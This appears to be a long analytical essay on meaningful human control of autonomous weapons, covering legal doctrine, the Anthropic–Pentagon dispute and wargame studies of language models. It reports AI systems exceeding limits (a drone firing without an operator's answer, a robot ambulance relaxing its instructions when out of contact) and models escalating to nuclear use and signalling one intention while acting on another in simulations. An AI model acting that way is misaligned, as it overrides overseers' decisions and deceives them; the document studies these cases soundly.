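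The main objection is that jamming also keeps new information from reaching the drone. If refugees enter the valley ten minutes after launch, headquarters may see them on satellite images but be unable to change the drone's instructions. An army that buys drones because it expects jamming can foresee this, so it has to plan every flight assuming nobody can call the drone back. That suggests limiting flights to short searches for military equipment in places where civilians are unlikely to appear. The ICRC would accept most of those limits, but it would also want someone to be able to shut the drone down in time, which jamming prevents.

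## The view that control is spread over a system's whole life

The two camps described so far disagree about whether a person must judge an attack when activating the weapon or closer to the strike. Some lawyers, philosophers and officers think both camps look at too short a period. People shape a weapon's behavior when they design its software, choose its training data, test it, train its crews and plan its missions. On this view, all these decisions are part of human control, and anyone who examines only the last decision may blame the wrong person.

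Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, gives an imaginary example in the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*. A Reaper drone detects enemy fighters in a vehicle in a remote area. It predicts the vehicle will reach houses in 15 seconds and prompts its operator for permission to fire. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer and kills six non-combatants. An inquiry into the operator alone would miss two earlier decisions. Somebody had allowed the drone to fire without a reply, and a campaign planner had approved it for strikes in remote areas.

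The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), by the lawyer Tim McFarland, goes further, arguing that because people write a weapon's software, they ultimately define its decision process. This is plainly true of the Harpy drone, whose makers listed the radar signals it attacks. The argument is less reassuring when software learns from examples, because engineers can choose every example and still not know which features of a picture the software relies on.

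### How an air force already divides the decision

In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who studied military targeting by talking to more than 50 practitioners, described a routine air strike. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives the compound's description and coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, and a recommended mix of weapons. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target.

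The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. A computer suggests when to release them, the pilot presses a switch, and satellite guidance steers the bombs to the compound. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. If a target appears after takeoff, the pilot may not even learn what kind of target it is.

Under Article 36's standard, a pilot who presses a switch when a computer prompts them to may not be exercising control. Ekelhof thinks it is more useful to ask whether the military organisation controls the decisions that matter. She calls this "distributed control".

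Her example shows that several people can share a judgment about a target, which is a good reason not to assess control from the cockpit alone. But everyone in the F-16 mission was deciding about one known compound. If planners send a drone to find any compound of a certain type, the lawyers can assess the type, the area and the drone's test record, but nobody assesses the building that the drone hits. The F-16 mission doesn't show that people can keep control without a particular target to judge.

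### Tracking and tracing

If dozens of people share control, an army needs a way to tell whether they together have enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. That theory requires that the process behind an action respond to reasons and belong to the person who acts.

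Their first condition, "tracking", requires the system, which includes the people and procedures around the weapon, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The system must not only get the right result but also behave differently if the facts change. In one demonstration they cite, software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was really detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

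The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

In desert trials, a loitering drone built to destroy self-propelled guns might attack guns, ignore lorries and break off when a car comes within 100 metres. If it keeps responding as a careful commander would want when the testers vary the light, dust and traffic, it passes the tracking test in the desert.

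The engineers know, however, that the drone often mistakes combine harvesters for guns. They mention this in a technical annex and assume that the army will keep the drone away from farms, but they don't feel responsible for its use. The commander who receives it accepts that she will answer for what it does, but her two-day course left out the annex, and she believes the drone can recognise any vehicle. Because nobody both understands the drone and accepts responsibility for its use, it fails the tracing test, even on a day when it hits only guns. If her brigade moves to wheat country in August, she will have no reason to leave the drone behind. Somebody could fix this by telling her about the harvesters, without changing any code.

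The two conditions place Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven between the main camps. They don't think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but they doubt that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough, because a commander may follow them and still misjudge the machine. In 2018 they concluded that robots that start attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings would not be under meaningful human control, but that future weapons might be if armies restricted them to suitable operations.

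Meeting both conditions does not make an attack lawful. If the commander knows about the harvesters and still sends the drone over farmland to gain an advantage, the drone's behavior reflects her bad reasons. On this theory, she controls the drone and is to blame.

A further difficulty with tracking is that the relevant reasons may not favour any single action, as Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. Suppose a drone could strike a gun that is about to shell a friendly platoon, but a car is driving past the gun. Two conscientious officers might decide differently, so engineers can't test the drone's choice against a single right answer. They would have to ask commanders beforehand how much risk to the car is acceptable, and some would disagree.

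### Replacing control with command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would abandon the word "control". They argue that it implies a person who oversees a machine and can step in, and that such oversight wastes the machine's speed and becomes impossible when an enemy jams the link. They would build instead on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which leaders tell subordinates what to achieve and why but let them work out how. A commander would give the machine an aim, some limits and an acceptable level of risk.

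Their example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify him and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle takes the detour after its message fails to get through, and the commander approves the decision afterwards.

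The ambulance relaxed one of its limits because it could not contact anyone. Hepworth and colleagues treat the episode as a success, and for an ambulance it may be. But an armed drone that did the same might extend its search into a village because its commander wanted the guns destroyed. Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that could not contact an operator would have to break off instead. Mission command also rests on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept does not apply to machines. Unlike a lieutenant, a drone that exceeds its orders has no career or conscience at stake.

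### The British and NATO standards

British policy comes closest to the whole-life view. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Like the American position, it allows people to control a weapon through its settings instead of supervising it live, for example in a ship's missile defences. But under the British policy, a "duty holder", the official who answers for a system's risks, should also not accept that responsibility unless satisfied that they can exercise enough control to match the risks.

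The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) turns the policy into instructions. Officials must identify people responsible for contributing factors, such as the correctness of training data, and set out who is ultimately responsible for each agreed use. If the army moved the gun-hunting drone from desert to farmland, officials would have to re-examine how people control it and who is responsible for it. They might well discover the annex while doing so.

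The instructions are partly aspirational. Their cover note describes them as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Meanwhile, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a new British government has "doubled down" on its military AI ambitions.

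NATO adopted its AI principles in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They cover both the development and use of AI, and The Cove quotes them as requiring that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Under the principles, each member decides whose responsibility it is. Hepworth and colleagues note that by 2025 experts in the CCW treaty talks were using a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

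### When everyone has a share

The main objection to the whole-life view is that nobody may exercise control when everyone shares it. Suppose the drone hits a harvester and kills the driver. The data team labelled its pictures correctly, and the testers ran every test in the contract. The planner relied on the testers' report, the commander stayed within the plan, and the operator launched when told to. Each of them can defend their own work and say somebody else was responsible. Trabucco calls this the "many hands problem", and she does not claim that the stages together amount to meaningful control.

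Hepworth and colleagues would hold the military unit accountable, which makes the problem worse because a court can't try a platoon as it can an officer. Britain's practice of naming people for each contributing factor is better. It works well if someone mislabelled the data, but less well if neither of two jobs covered the mistake, as happened with the annex.

The tracing condition answers the objection more directly because it requires one person to have both the understanding and the responsibility. In practice, this demands a lot of the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over.

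### The responsibility gap

Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm for which somebody ought to answer, but nobody had the knowledge and control that would make blaming them fair. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, based an argument against autonomous weapons on this idea in 2007. He imagined a machine that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, without any malfunction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

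1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control or foresee.
3. The designers could not foresee what a machine would do after learning from experience, and they may have warned the army that it could choose badly.
4. The commander did not control the choice, because the more freely a machine chooses, the less her orders determine what it does.
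5. The machine cannot answer for the deaths either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so using the machine is wrong.

The argument applies only to machines with a great deal of freedom. If Harpy attacks the wrong radar, investigators can ask who compiled its library and who chose the area. The fourth premise is also open to challenge. A commander still controls whether to release an unpredictable weapon, and people routinely blame others for reckless gambles. Sparrow considered the reply that the commander accepts the risk, as with a shell that may miss, but thought it unfair to hold her responsible once the machine chooses its own targets. He seems right that she should not be punished as if she had ordered the killing, but it could be fair to punish her for taking an unreasonable risk.

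Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap, because a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment. This shows that people caused the deployment, but not that any of them knew enough to deserve blame.

### What a commander must have known

International law already punishes commanders for some crimes they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if subordinates commit war crimes and the superior knew or had reason to know, but failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The test in Article 86 of Additional Protocol I is whether superiors had information that "should have enabled them to conclude" that a breach was happening or about to happen. The test for military commanders in the statute of the International Criminal Court is whether they "should have known", which the court's judges have read as including a duty to find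 out.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a general warning can be enough to put a commander on notice. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave the example of a commander who learns that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. A drone's poor test record is a similar warning, but the doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. The doctrine could apply to a colonel who lets a captain knowingly launch the drone at farmers. To convict the captain, prosecutors would have to prove that she committed a crime herself, which usually requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness.

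Statistics make it harder to say what a commander knew. Suppose trials suggest that 2% of the drone's strikes hit the wrong object. Before any single strike, she has good reason to expect success. Over 50 independent strikes, the chance of at least one wrong hit is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so she has reason to know that a mistake is likely, but not when or where. The law allows attackers to accept some risk of error, though no treaty specifies how much. A 2% rate would not make her a criminal, but a 40% rate near a town might make the launch reckless.

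The test is hardest to apply when an unpredictable system fails in a way that never appeared in trials. If the drone starts attacking harvesters only after a software update, the commander had no warning and is probably not guilty of the first deaths. Once a report reaches her, she has that warning and must restrict or ground the drone. The test therefore works from the second failure onwards, provided somebody records the first. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the British ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

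Frequent updates also make a weapon's past record a poorer guide to how it will behave. The Cove's article describes a commander who has 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's software, which she did not build or review and cannot fully audit. It suggests a new legal review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a targeting tool. It also proposes flagging recommendations from recently updated models. The flag would not stop a strike, but it would require extra records and make it harder for a commander to say later that she had no warning.

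The same test applies to commanders of cyber units. The *Tallinn Manual* accepts that commanders cannot be expected to know cyber operations in depth and may rely to some extent on their staff. But it says that technical complexity alone does not excuse them, and neither does negligently failing to learn. With an AI agent, a commander should at least ask which methods it may use and what it did in tests.

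Suppose an AI agent sent to stop an airfield's fuel pumps cuts off a hospital's power. Investigators may learn more from its logs than they would from a wrecked drone, if the agent was able to send the logs out of the network. But command responsibility concerns war crimes. If the operation happens in peacetime, or erases records without amounting to an attack, there may be no war crime to hold the commander responsible for, however severe the damage.

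### Negligence and the state's responsibility

Because negligence does not require intent, it covers some cases that command responsibility misses. An American court martial can convict an officer of neglecting a duty, and a bereaved family might try to sue the drone's maker for hiding the harvester problem in an annex. Negligence lawsuits are hard to win, though, because American law protects the government from claims over combat in wartime and often protects contractors who built what the government specified.

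Even without autonomous weapons, the law is lenient about mistakes in war. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, because it judged the attack unintentional. Part of the accountability gap that people attribute to autonomous weapons therefore existed long before those weapons did.

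A state is also responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whichever officer was at fault, and Additional Protocol I makes it liable for compensation, where appropriate, if it violates the law. This gives governments a reason to buy predictable weapons. But victims often cannot find a court that will hear them, and a government may argue that a reasonable mistake broke no rule. Compensation also would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person who could fairly be blamed.

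### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, people sometimes blame the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

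Kozlovski discusses a civilian case, the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. The driver was partly to blame because she had not been watching the road, but Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Kozlovski explains that the tracing condition requires more than naming the safety driver as responsible. She would also need suitable training and a car designed so that she could act on her responsibility.

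Trabucco's drone operator is in a worse position, because he has 15 seconds to decide and the weapon fires if he takes too long. The whole-life view could protect him by leading investigators to the designers and the planner. It could also be used against him if an army cites years of design reviews as proof of control and then blames him. Under the British rule, duty holders are to refuse a system they cannot adequately control, which is a sensible safeguard because it applies before anyone is hurt. But duty holders are usually senior, and the rule does not give the operator a similar right to refuse.

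## The view that language-model agents are unfit for lethal tasks

The whole-life view depends on people's earlier decisions still shaping an attack when it happens. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that those decisions no longer shape the attack if an AI agent built on a language model sorts the intelligence. Davidovic thinks such agents can take over the most important steps in the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, even if a person approves every strike.

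She objects to language-model agents that combine intelligence, assess possible targets or manage a battle in lethal operations. Most proposed rules on autonomous weapons would not cover these agents as long as an officer made the final decision. She isn't asking for a general ban on military AI or even on AI agents, and she accepts that human control can make image recognition on a one-way attack drone safer. The engineer Missy Cummings takes a stricter position in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025).

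It is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using language-model agents for lethal tasks. Anduril's Lattice software merges data from thousands of sensors and recommends actions, but Davidovic knows of no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The Pentagon clearly wants such agents. Its January 2026 strategy promised them for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and it has offered $100 million in prizes for software that turns plain-language orders into tasks for uncrewed vehicles.

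### A hostage among the trucks

In Davidovic's example, a commander believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells an agent to work out which. Unlike older software, which could search only for things programmers had anticipated, the agent can start from the commander's plain-language instruction. It finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothes, and reports which truck is most likely.

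She identifies four features that make agents good at this work. The right-hand column applies each one to the trucks.

| Feature | What the agent can do | What it might decide about the trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Gather more data, or consult a person, when it sees fit | Whether to send another drone, and when the evidence is good enough to report |
| Interpretation | Make sense of mixed and conflicting sources | Whether a patch of blue is a jacket or a tarpaulin |
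| Goal-directed behaviour | Break an order into smaller tasks and reorder them | Whether to check every truck or concentrate on two |
| Memory | Use past observations to interpret new ones | Whether to accept a weaker match because shade distorted the colours last time |

The commander sees only the answer, not these decisions. Suppose there are six trucks, each equally likely at first to hold the hostage, and a camera is four times as likely to pick up blue on a truck if the hostage is in it. If the agent treats three sightings of blue on one truck as independent clues, the odds that the hostage is in that truck rise from 1:5 to 64:5, a probability of about 93%. If all three cameras saw the same patch of blue, the sightings amount to one clue, and the odds are 4:5, or about 44%.

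If the commander then orders strikes on the other five trucks, the risk of killing the hostage is about 7% on the first reading and 56% on the second. The commander decides to strike, but the agent made the decision that matters most to the hostage before anyone saw a recommendation, when it chose whether to count the blue once or three times.

### Approval at the end

Governments and scholars want human judgment in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, responsibility and dignity. Davidovic looks for a minimum that would serve any of them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

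1. Human judgment must at least form part of the explanation of why an attack turned out as it did.
2. The main explanations for why one target was hit and not another are the intentions behind the mission and the data used to identify and assess targets.
3. An agent that merges data and manages the battle processes both. It turns the commander's intention into smaller goals of its own, and it chooses which data count.
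4. A person who approves the result therefore has too little influence on the outcome to meet even the minimum.

One of the three objections she considers is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. She agrees that people needn't decide at every step, but says that at some point their judgment is too remote from the outcome to explain it. She thinks an agent has passed that point when it rewrites its plan as conditions change, drawing on memories its testers never saw.

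Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She concedes that real supervision would satisfy at least some who want human judgment, but argues that the agent makes too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to follow. The supervisor would need another AI system to interpret the first, and would end up judging whether the agents seemed to be working properly rather than whether a truck is a lawful target.

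The third objection is that a person still makes the final choice. She replies with the case of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the suspect was nearby and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor makes the final choice, but she charges an innocent man because of what the officer left out.

This is a good account of what happens when a filter hides something important, but it is less convincing about filters that work. Intelligence staff have always decided what reaches a commander, and the F-16 pilot in the previous section never analysed the evidence about the compound he bombed. A supporter can answer that those staff were people, who could explain their choices and take the blame for them. That is a strong answer if the purpose of human judgment is responsibility, but if the purpose is safety, it matters more whether the agent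 overlooks fewer alibis than human analysts do, which only testing can establish.

The argument also depends on how much data the agent has sorted. A commander with ten minutes and six trucks could open the three camera images and notice the tarpaulin, but a commander who receives a new recommendation every minute, each drawn from hundreds of sensors, could not check the evidence this way.

Davidovic considers a ban on using these agents to merge data and analyse intelligence, but rejects it as unrealistic because industry, and to some extent armed forces, already use them. She leaves open whether they should be banned in an ideal world. She wants governments to stop relying on human approval where it is only "window dressing", and to develop new tests, including tests of people and agents working together. She also wants them to build in some rules that are not left to a language model to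 interpret, and to limit how far human judgment can be from the outcome.

These proposals are sensible but don't fully fit her conclusion. If nobody can justify using such agents to choose targets, better testing would make the practice safer but still unjustified. Widespread use doesn't rule out a ban, since many governments gave up anti-personnel mines that their armies already had. The stronger practical objection is that a ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count mines, but an agent that finds a hostage for a rescue team can find a target for a missile with no change to its code.

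### What Anthropic refused

A company can refuse to sell its model for certain uses without waiting for a treaty, as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried to do with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use, so these limits existed only in the terms.

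Anthropic's refusal was much narrower than Davidovic's. Claude helped sort and analyse information in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by Palantir, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that relays BBC reporting. Anthropic's terms did not rule out that kind of work, which is close to what worries Davidovic most.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law had not been written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

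Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

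Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, called Anthropic hostile and the risk unacceptable. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

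### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once it was running on military systems. By then the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

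In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation. It was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the Department of War had "ample support" for finding a security risk of the kind the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

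Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports some of the reasoning that the two judges in the majority had tried out at the May hearing. Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous killing. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so unpredictability alone would be an equal objection to whatever replaced it. The remaining objection is distrust of the company. The government's lawyer told the Washington judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

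The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, later than planned because so many of its systems contained the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

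### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case is partly about democracy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, makes the argument more calmly. He argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but should not become embedded in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations.

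If five suppliers each set their own limits, a headquarters using all five models also has to know which contract covers which task, possibly in the middle of a battle. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to phone for permission if it needed an exception. No commander would want to depend on that call. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond setting its two restrictions and offering exceptions to them.

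The democratic argument is persuasive about who should decide what the military does, and Amodei said he agreed that private companies should not. It is a much weaker reason for punishing a company that won't sell. It also applies differently to Anthropic's two restrictions. A helicopter maker that publishes a maximum load is not taking over military decisions, and Anthropic made a similar statement about its product when it said Claude was too unreliable to kill unsupervised. The Pentagon could have tested that claim. The objection to surveillance rested partly on a belief that the law was out of date, which in a democracy is normally for legislators to fix.

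"Lawful" is also a weak limit on weapons, because American law does not require a person to approve each strike. NSPM-11 also requires every supplier's AI models to be controllable. If Davidovic is right that nobody can follow an agent in real time as it merges data, such agents may meet this requirement only if correction after the fact counts as control.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

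The two companies' terms on weapons sound similar, but Anthropic's prohibition would have applied whatever the Pentagon's policy was, while OpenAI's applies only where the law or the department's rules already require human control. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI says that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. But the 2023 directive already allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

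OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates its own safety software, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. A model in a distant data centre can't easily steer a drone that has lost its radio link. But it could still merge sensor data at a headquarters and propose targets, which is the use Davidovic objects to. Amodei told his employees that the agreed safety layer was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo quoted in the California ruling. He was describing a competitor, but Anthropic itself had no technical safeguard that could stop the military from misusing Claude.

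Other developers have been less restrictive than Anthropic. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, and xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a year later. 정 reports that the Pentagon expanded its work with both companies, and with OpenAI, as it moved away from Anthropic.

### Language models in simulated crises

Amodei's argument about weapons depends on how reliably a model would behave with lethal authority. The public experiments closest to testing this put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The models could signal one intention while acting on another.

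At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive as a known deadline approached, so a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged it.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran more games with older models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, eight imaginary countries, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. The researchers ran five models through three scenarios ten times each, for a total of 150 games. All five models tended to escalate, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were uncommon and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without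 the usual safety training, which suggests that such training can reduce the danger.

Neither experiment compared the models with people playing the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with simulated teams in a crisis between the United States and China. The models often agreed with the experts on broad strategy, but they could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected their choices considerably.

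These results are a reason not to let a language model run a war, which no government has said it plans to do, but they are weaker evidence about software that ranks targets for an artillery brigade. Payne's models chose among threats, concessions and nuclear strikes on behalf of a country, while a military agent would work on a narrower task with real sensor data, under rules of engagement, and usually with an officer approving the result. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game or a piece of fiction, where escalation makes a more interesting story than backing down. A model might be more or less cautious if it believed that people would die. The 95% figure comes from one set of rules and three models that their makers have since replaced, so it doesn't show how often a fielded system would go wrong.

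A test closer to Davidovic's concern would give an agent and a team of human analysts the same raw recordings from an exercise in which the organisers know what was in every truck. The organisers could then compare the two target lists, change one detail, such as a deadline or a misleading memory, and run the test again. If the agent's list changed even though nothing about the trucks had, an officer who saw only the final recommendation could not tell that the detail had affected it.

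## Whether limits set at activation hold until the weapon strikes

Much of the argument between the Pentagon and the ICRC depends on the factual question of whether a commander activating a weapon can predict well enough what it will attack. The view that judgment before activation is enough requires that she can, and the ICRC doubts this when the targets are people. Both sides think the answer varies by weapon.

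The prediction can be an error rate, such as one wrong strike in 50, as long as the commander also knows roughly who a wrong strike might harm. It doesn't have to identify the exact vehicle the weapon will hit. But testers measure the error rate in one place and the army uses the weapon in another, so the prediction becomes less reliable the more the two places differ.

### How a prediction goes wrong

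The simplest problem is that people and vehicles move. A tank formation may scatter, and a yard that held only army lorries at dawn may hold a vegetable market by nine o'clock. The commander's information was correct when she got it, but the drone attacks whatever is there when it arrives.

The enemy also tries to make predictions fail. A decoy, such as a plywood rocket launcher in an empty field, only wastes a drone. Disguise is worse for civilians, because if an army hides its launchers under the covers of farm lorries, its opponent must either miss them or broaden the target profile to include farm lorries.

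Cameras also show less detail than people tend to imagine. Suppose a drone flying at 500 metres has a camera that points straight down, with a 60-degree field of view and pictures 1,920 pixels wide. Each picture covers ground about 577 metres wide, or 30 centimetres per pixel, so an eight-metre lorry is about 27 pixels long. Dust or fading light removes some of that detail. Flying lower gives a sharper picture of a smaller area, so the search takes longer.

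Software does worst with objects unlike those in its training data, and its confidence score may still be high when it is wrong. Many image classifiers divide 100% among the categories they were trained on. A lorry stacked with beehives might score 90% as a rocket launcher because it looks even less like a tank or a bus. A rule that the drone may attack only at 90% or above would not prevent an attack on the beekeeper's lorry.

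If the radio link fails, nobody can send the drone new information about the vegetable market. Jamming satellite navigation can also undermine the area limit. If the drone's position estimate is off by 600 metres, the box it searches will be off by the same distance.

Long searches make all of these failures more likely, because more vehicles pass, the light changes and the commander's information gets older. A ship's gun that fires at missiles for a few seconds while a sailor watches avoids most of these failures.

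Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, is more pessimistic. He thinks the law requires attackers to fully predict a weapon's choices, and argues that nobody can do this for machine-learning systems because they adapt in real time and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. But the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, which is less than full prediction. Developers can also train software and then freeze it before launch. A frozen program can still surprise its users, but the surprises come from its surroundings, which testers can at least sample.

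### Two wrong matches in 40 square kilometres

In an illustrative case, a commander sends drones to find two rocket launchers in 40 square kilometres of farmland that also contains 200 civilian vehicles. The drones scan each vehicle once, and their software wrongly matches 1% of civilian vehicles to its profile of a launcher. She should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 wrong matches.

She then tightens the limits, by shrinking the area or keeping the drones away from the main road, so that only 40 civilian vehicles come into view. The expected number of wrong matches falls to 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, or two in every five such missions. The table adds two assumptions, that the software recognises 90% of real launchers and that both launchers are still inside the tighter limits.

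| | 200 civilian vehicles | 40 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong matches | 2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one wrong match, if errors are independent | 87% | 33% |
| Expected correct matches | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Correct matches as a share of all expected matches | 47% | 82% |

Under the looser limits, more than half of the expected matches are wrong even at an error rate of 1%, because civilian vehicles outnumber launchers by 100 to one. If the launchers have already driven away, every match is wrong under either set of limits.

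The calculation leaves out repeated looks and new arrivals. Drones often pass over the same vehicle more than once. If they saw each of the 200 vehicles five times, with an independent 1% risk of error each time, the software would wrongly match nearly ten of them at least once. In practice the looks are not independent. The errors may all be milk tankers, which the software gets wrong every time. Repeated looks would then add few errors, but the arrival of a dairy's whole fleet would add many. If five new vehicles enter the area each minute, a 30-minute search takes in another 150, which raises the expected number of wrong matches from 2 to 3.5, even with only one look at each vehicle.

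The sum also doesn't measure harm. A wrong match might be an empty van or a full bus, and a drone with one warhead can strike only once, however many matches its software finds. The 1% figure comes from trials, and smoke or snow might raise it to 5%.

Tighter limits also have a drawback, because a smaller box is more likely to leave out a launcher. A commander under fire from those launchers has a strong reason to draw a bigger box.

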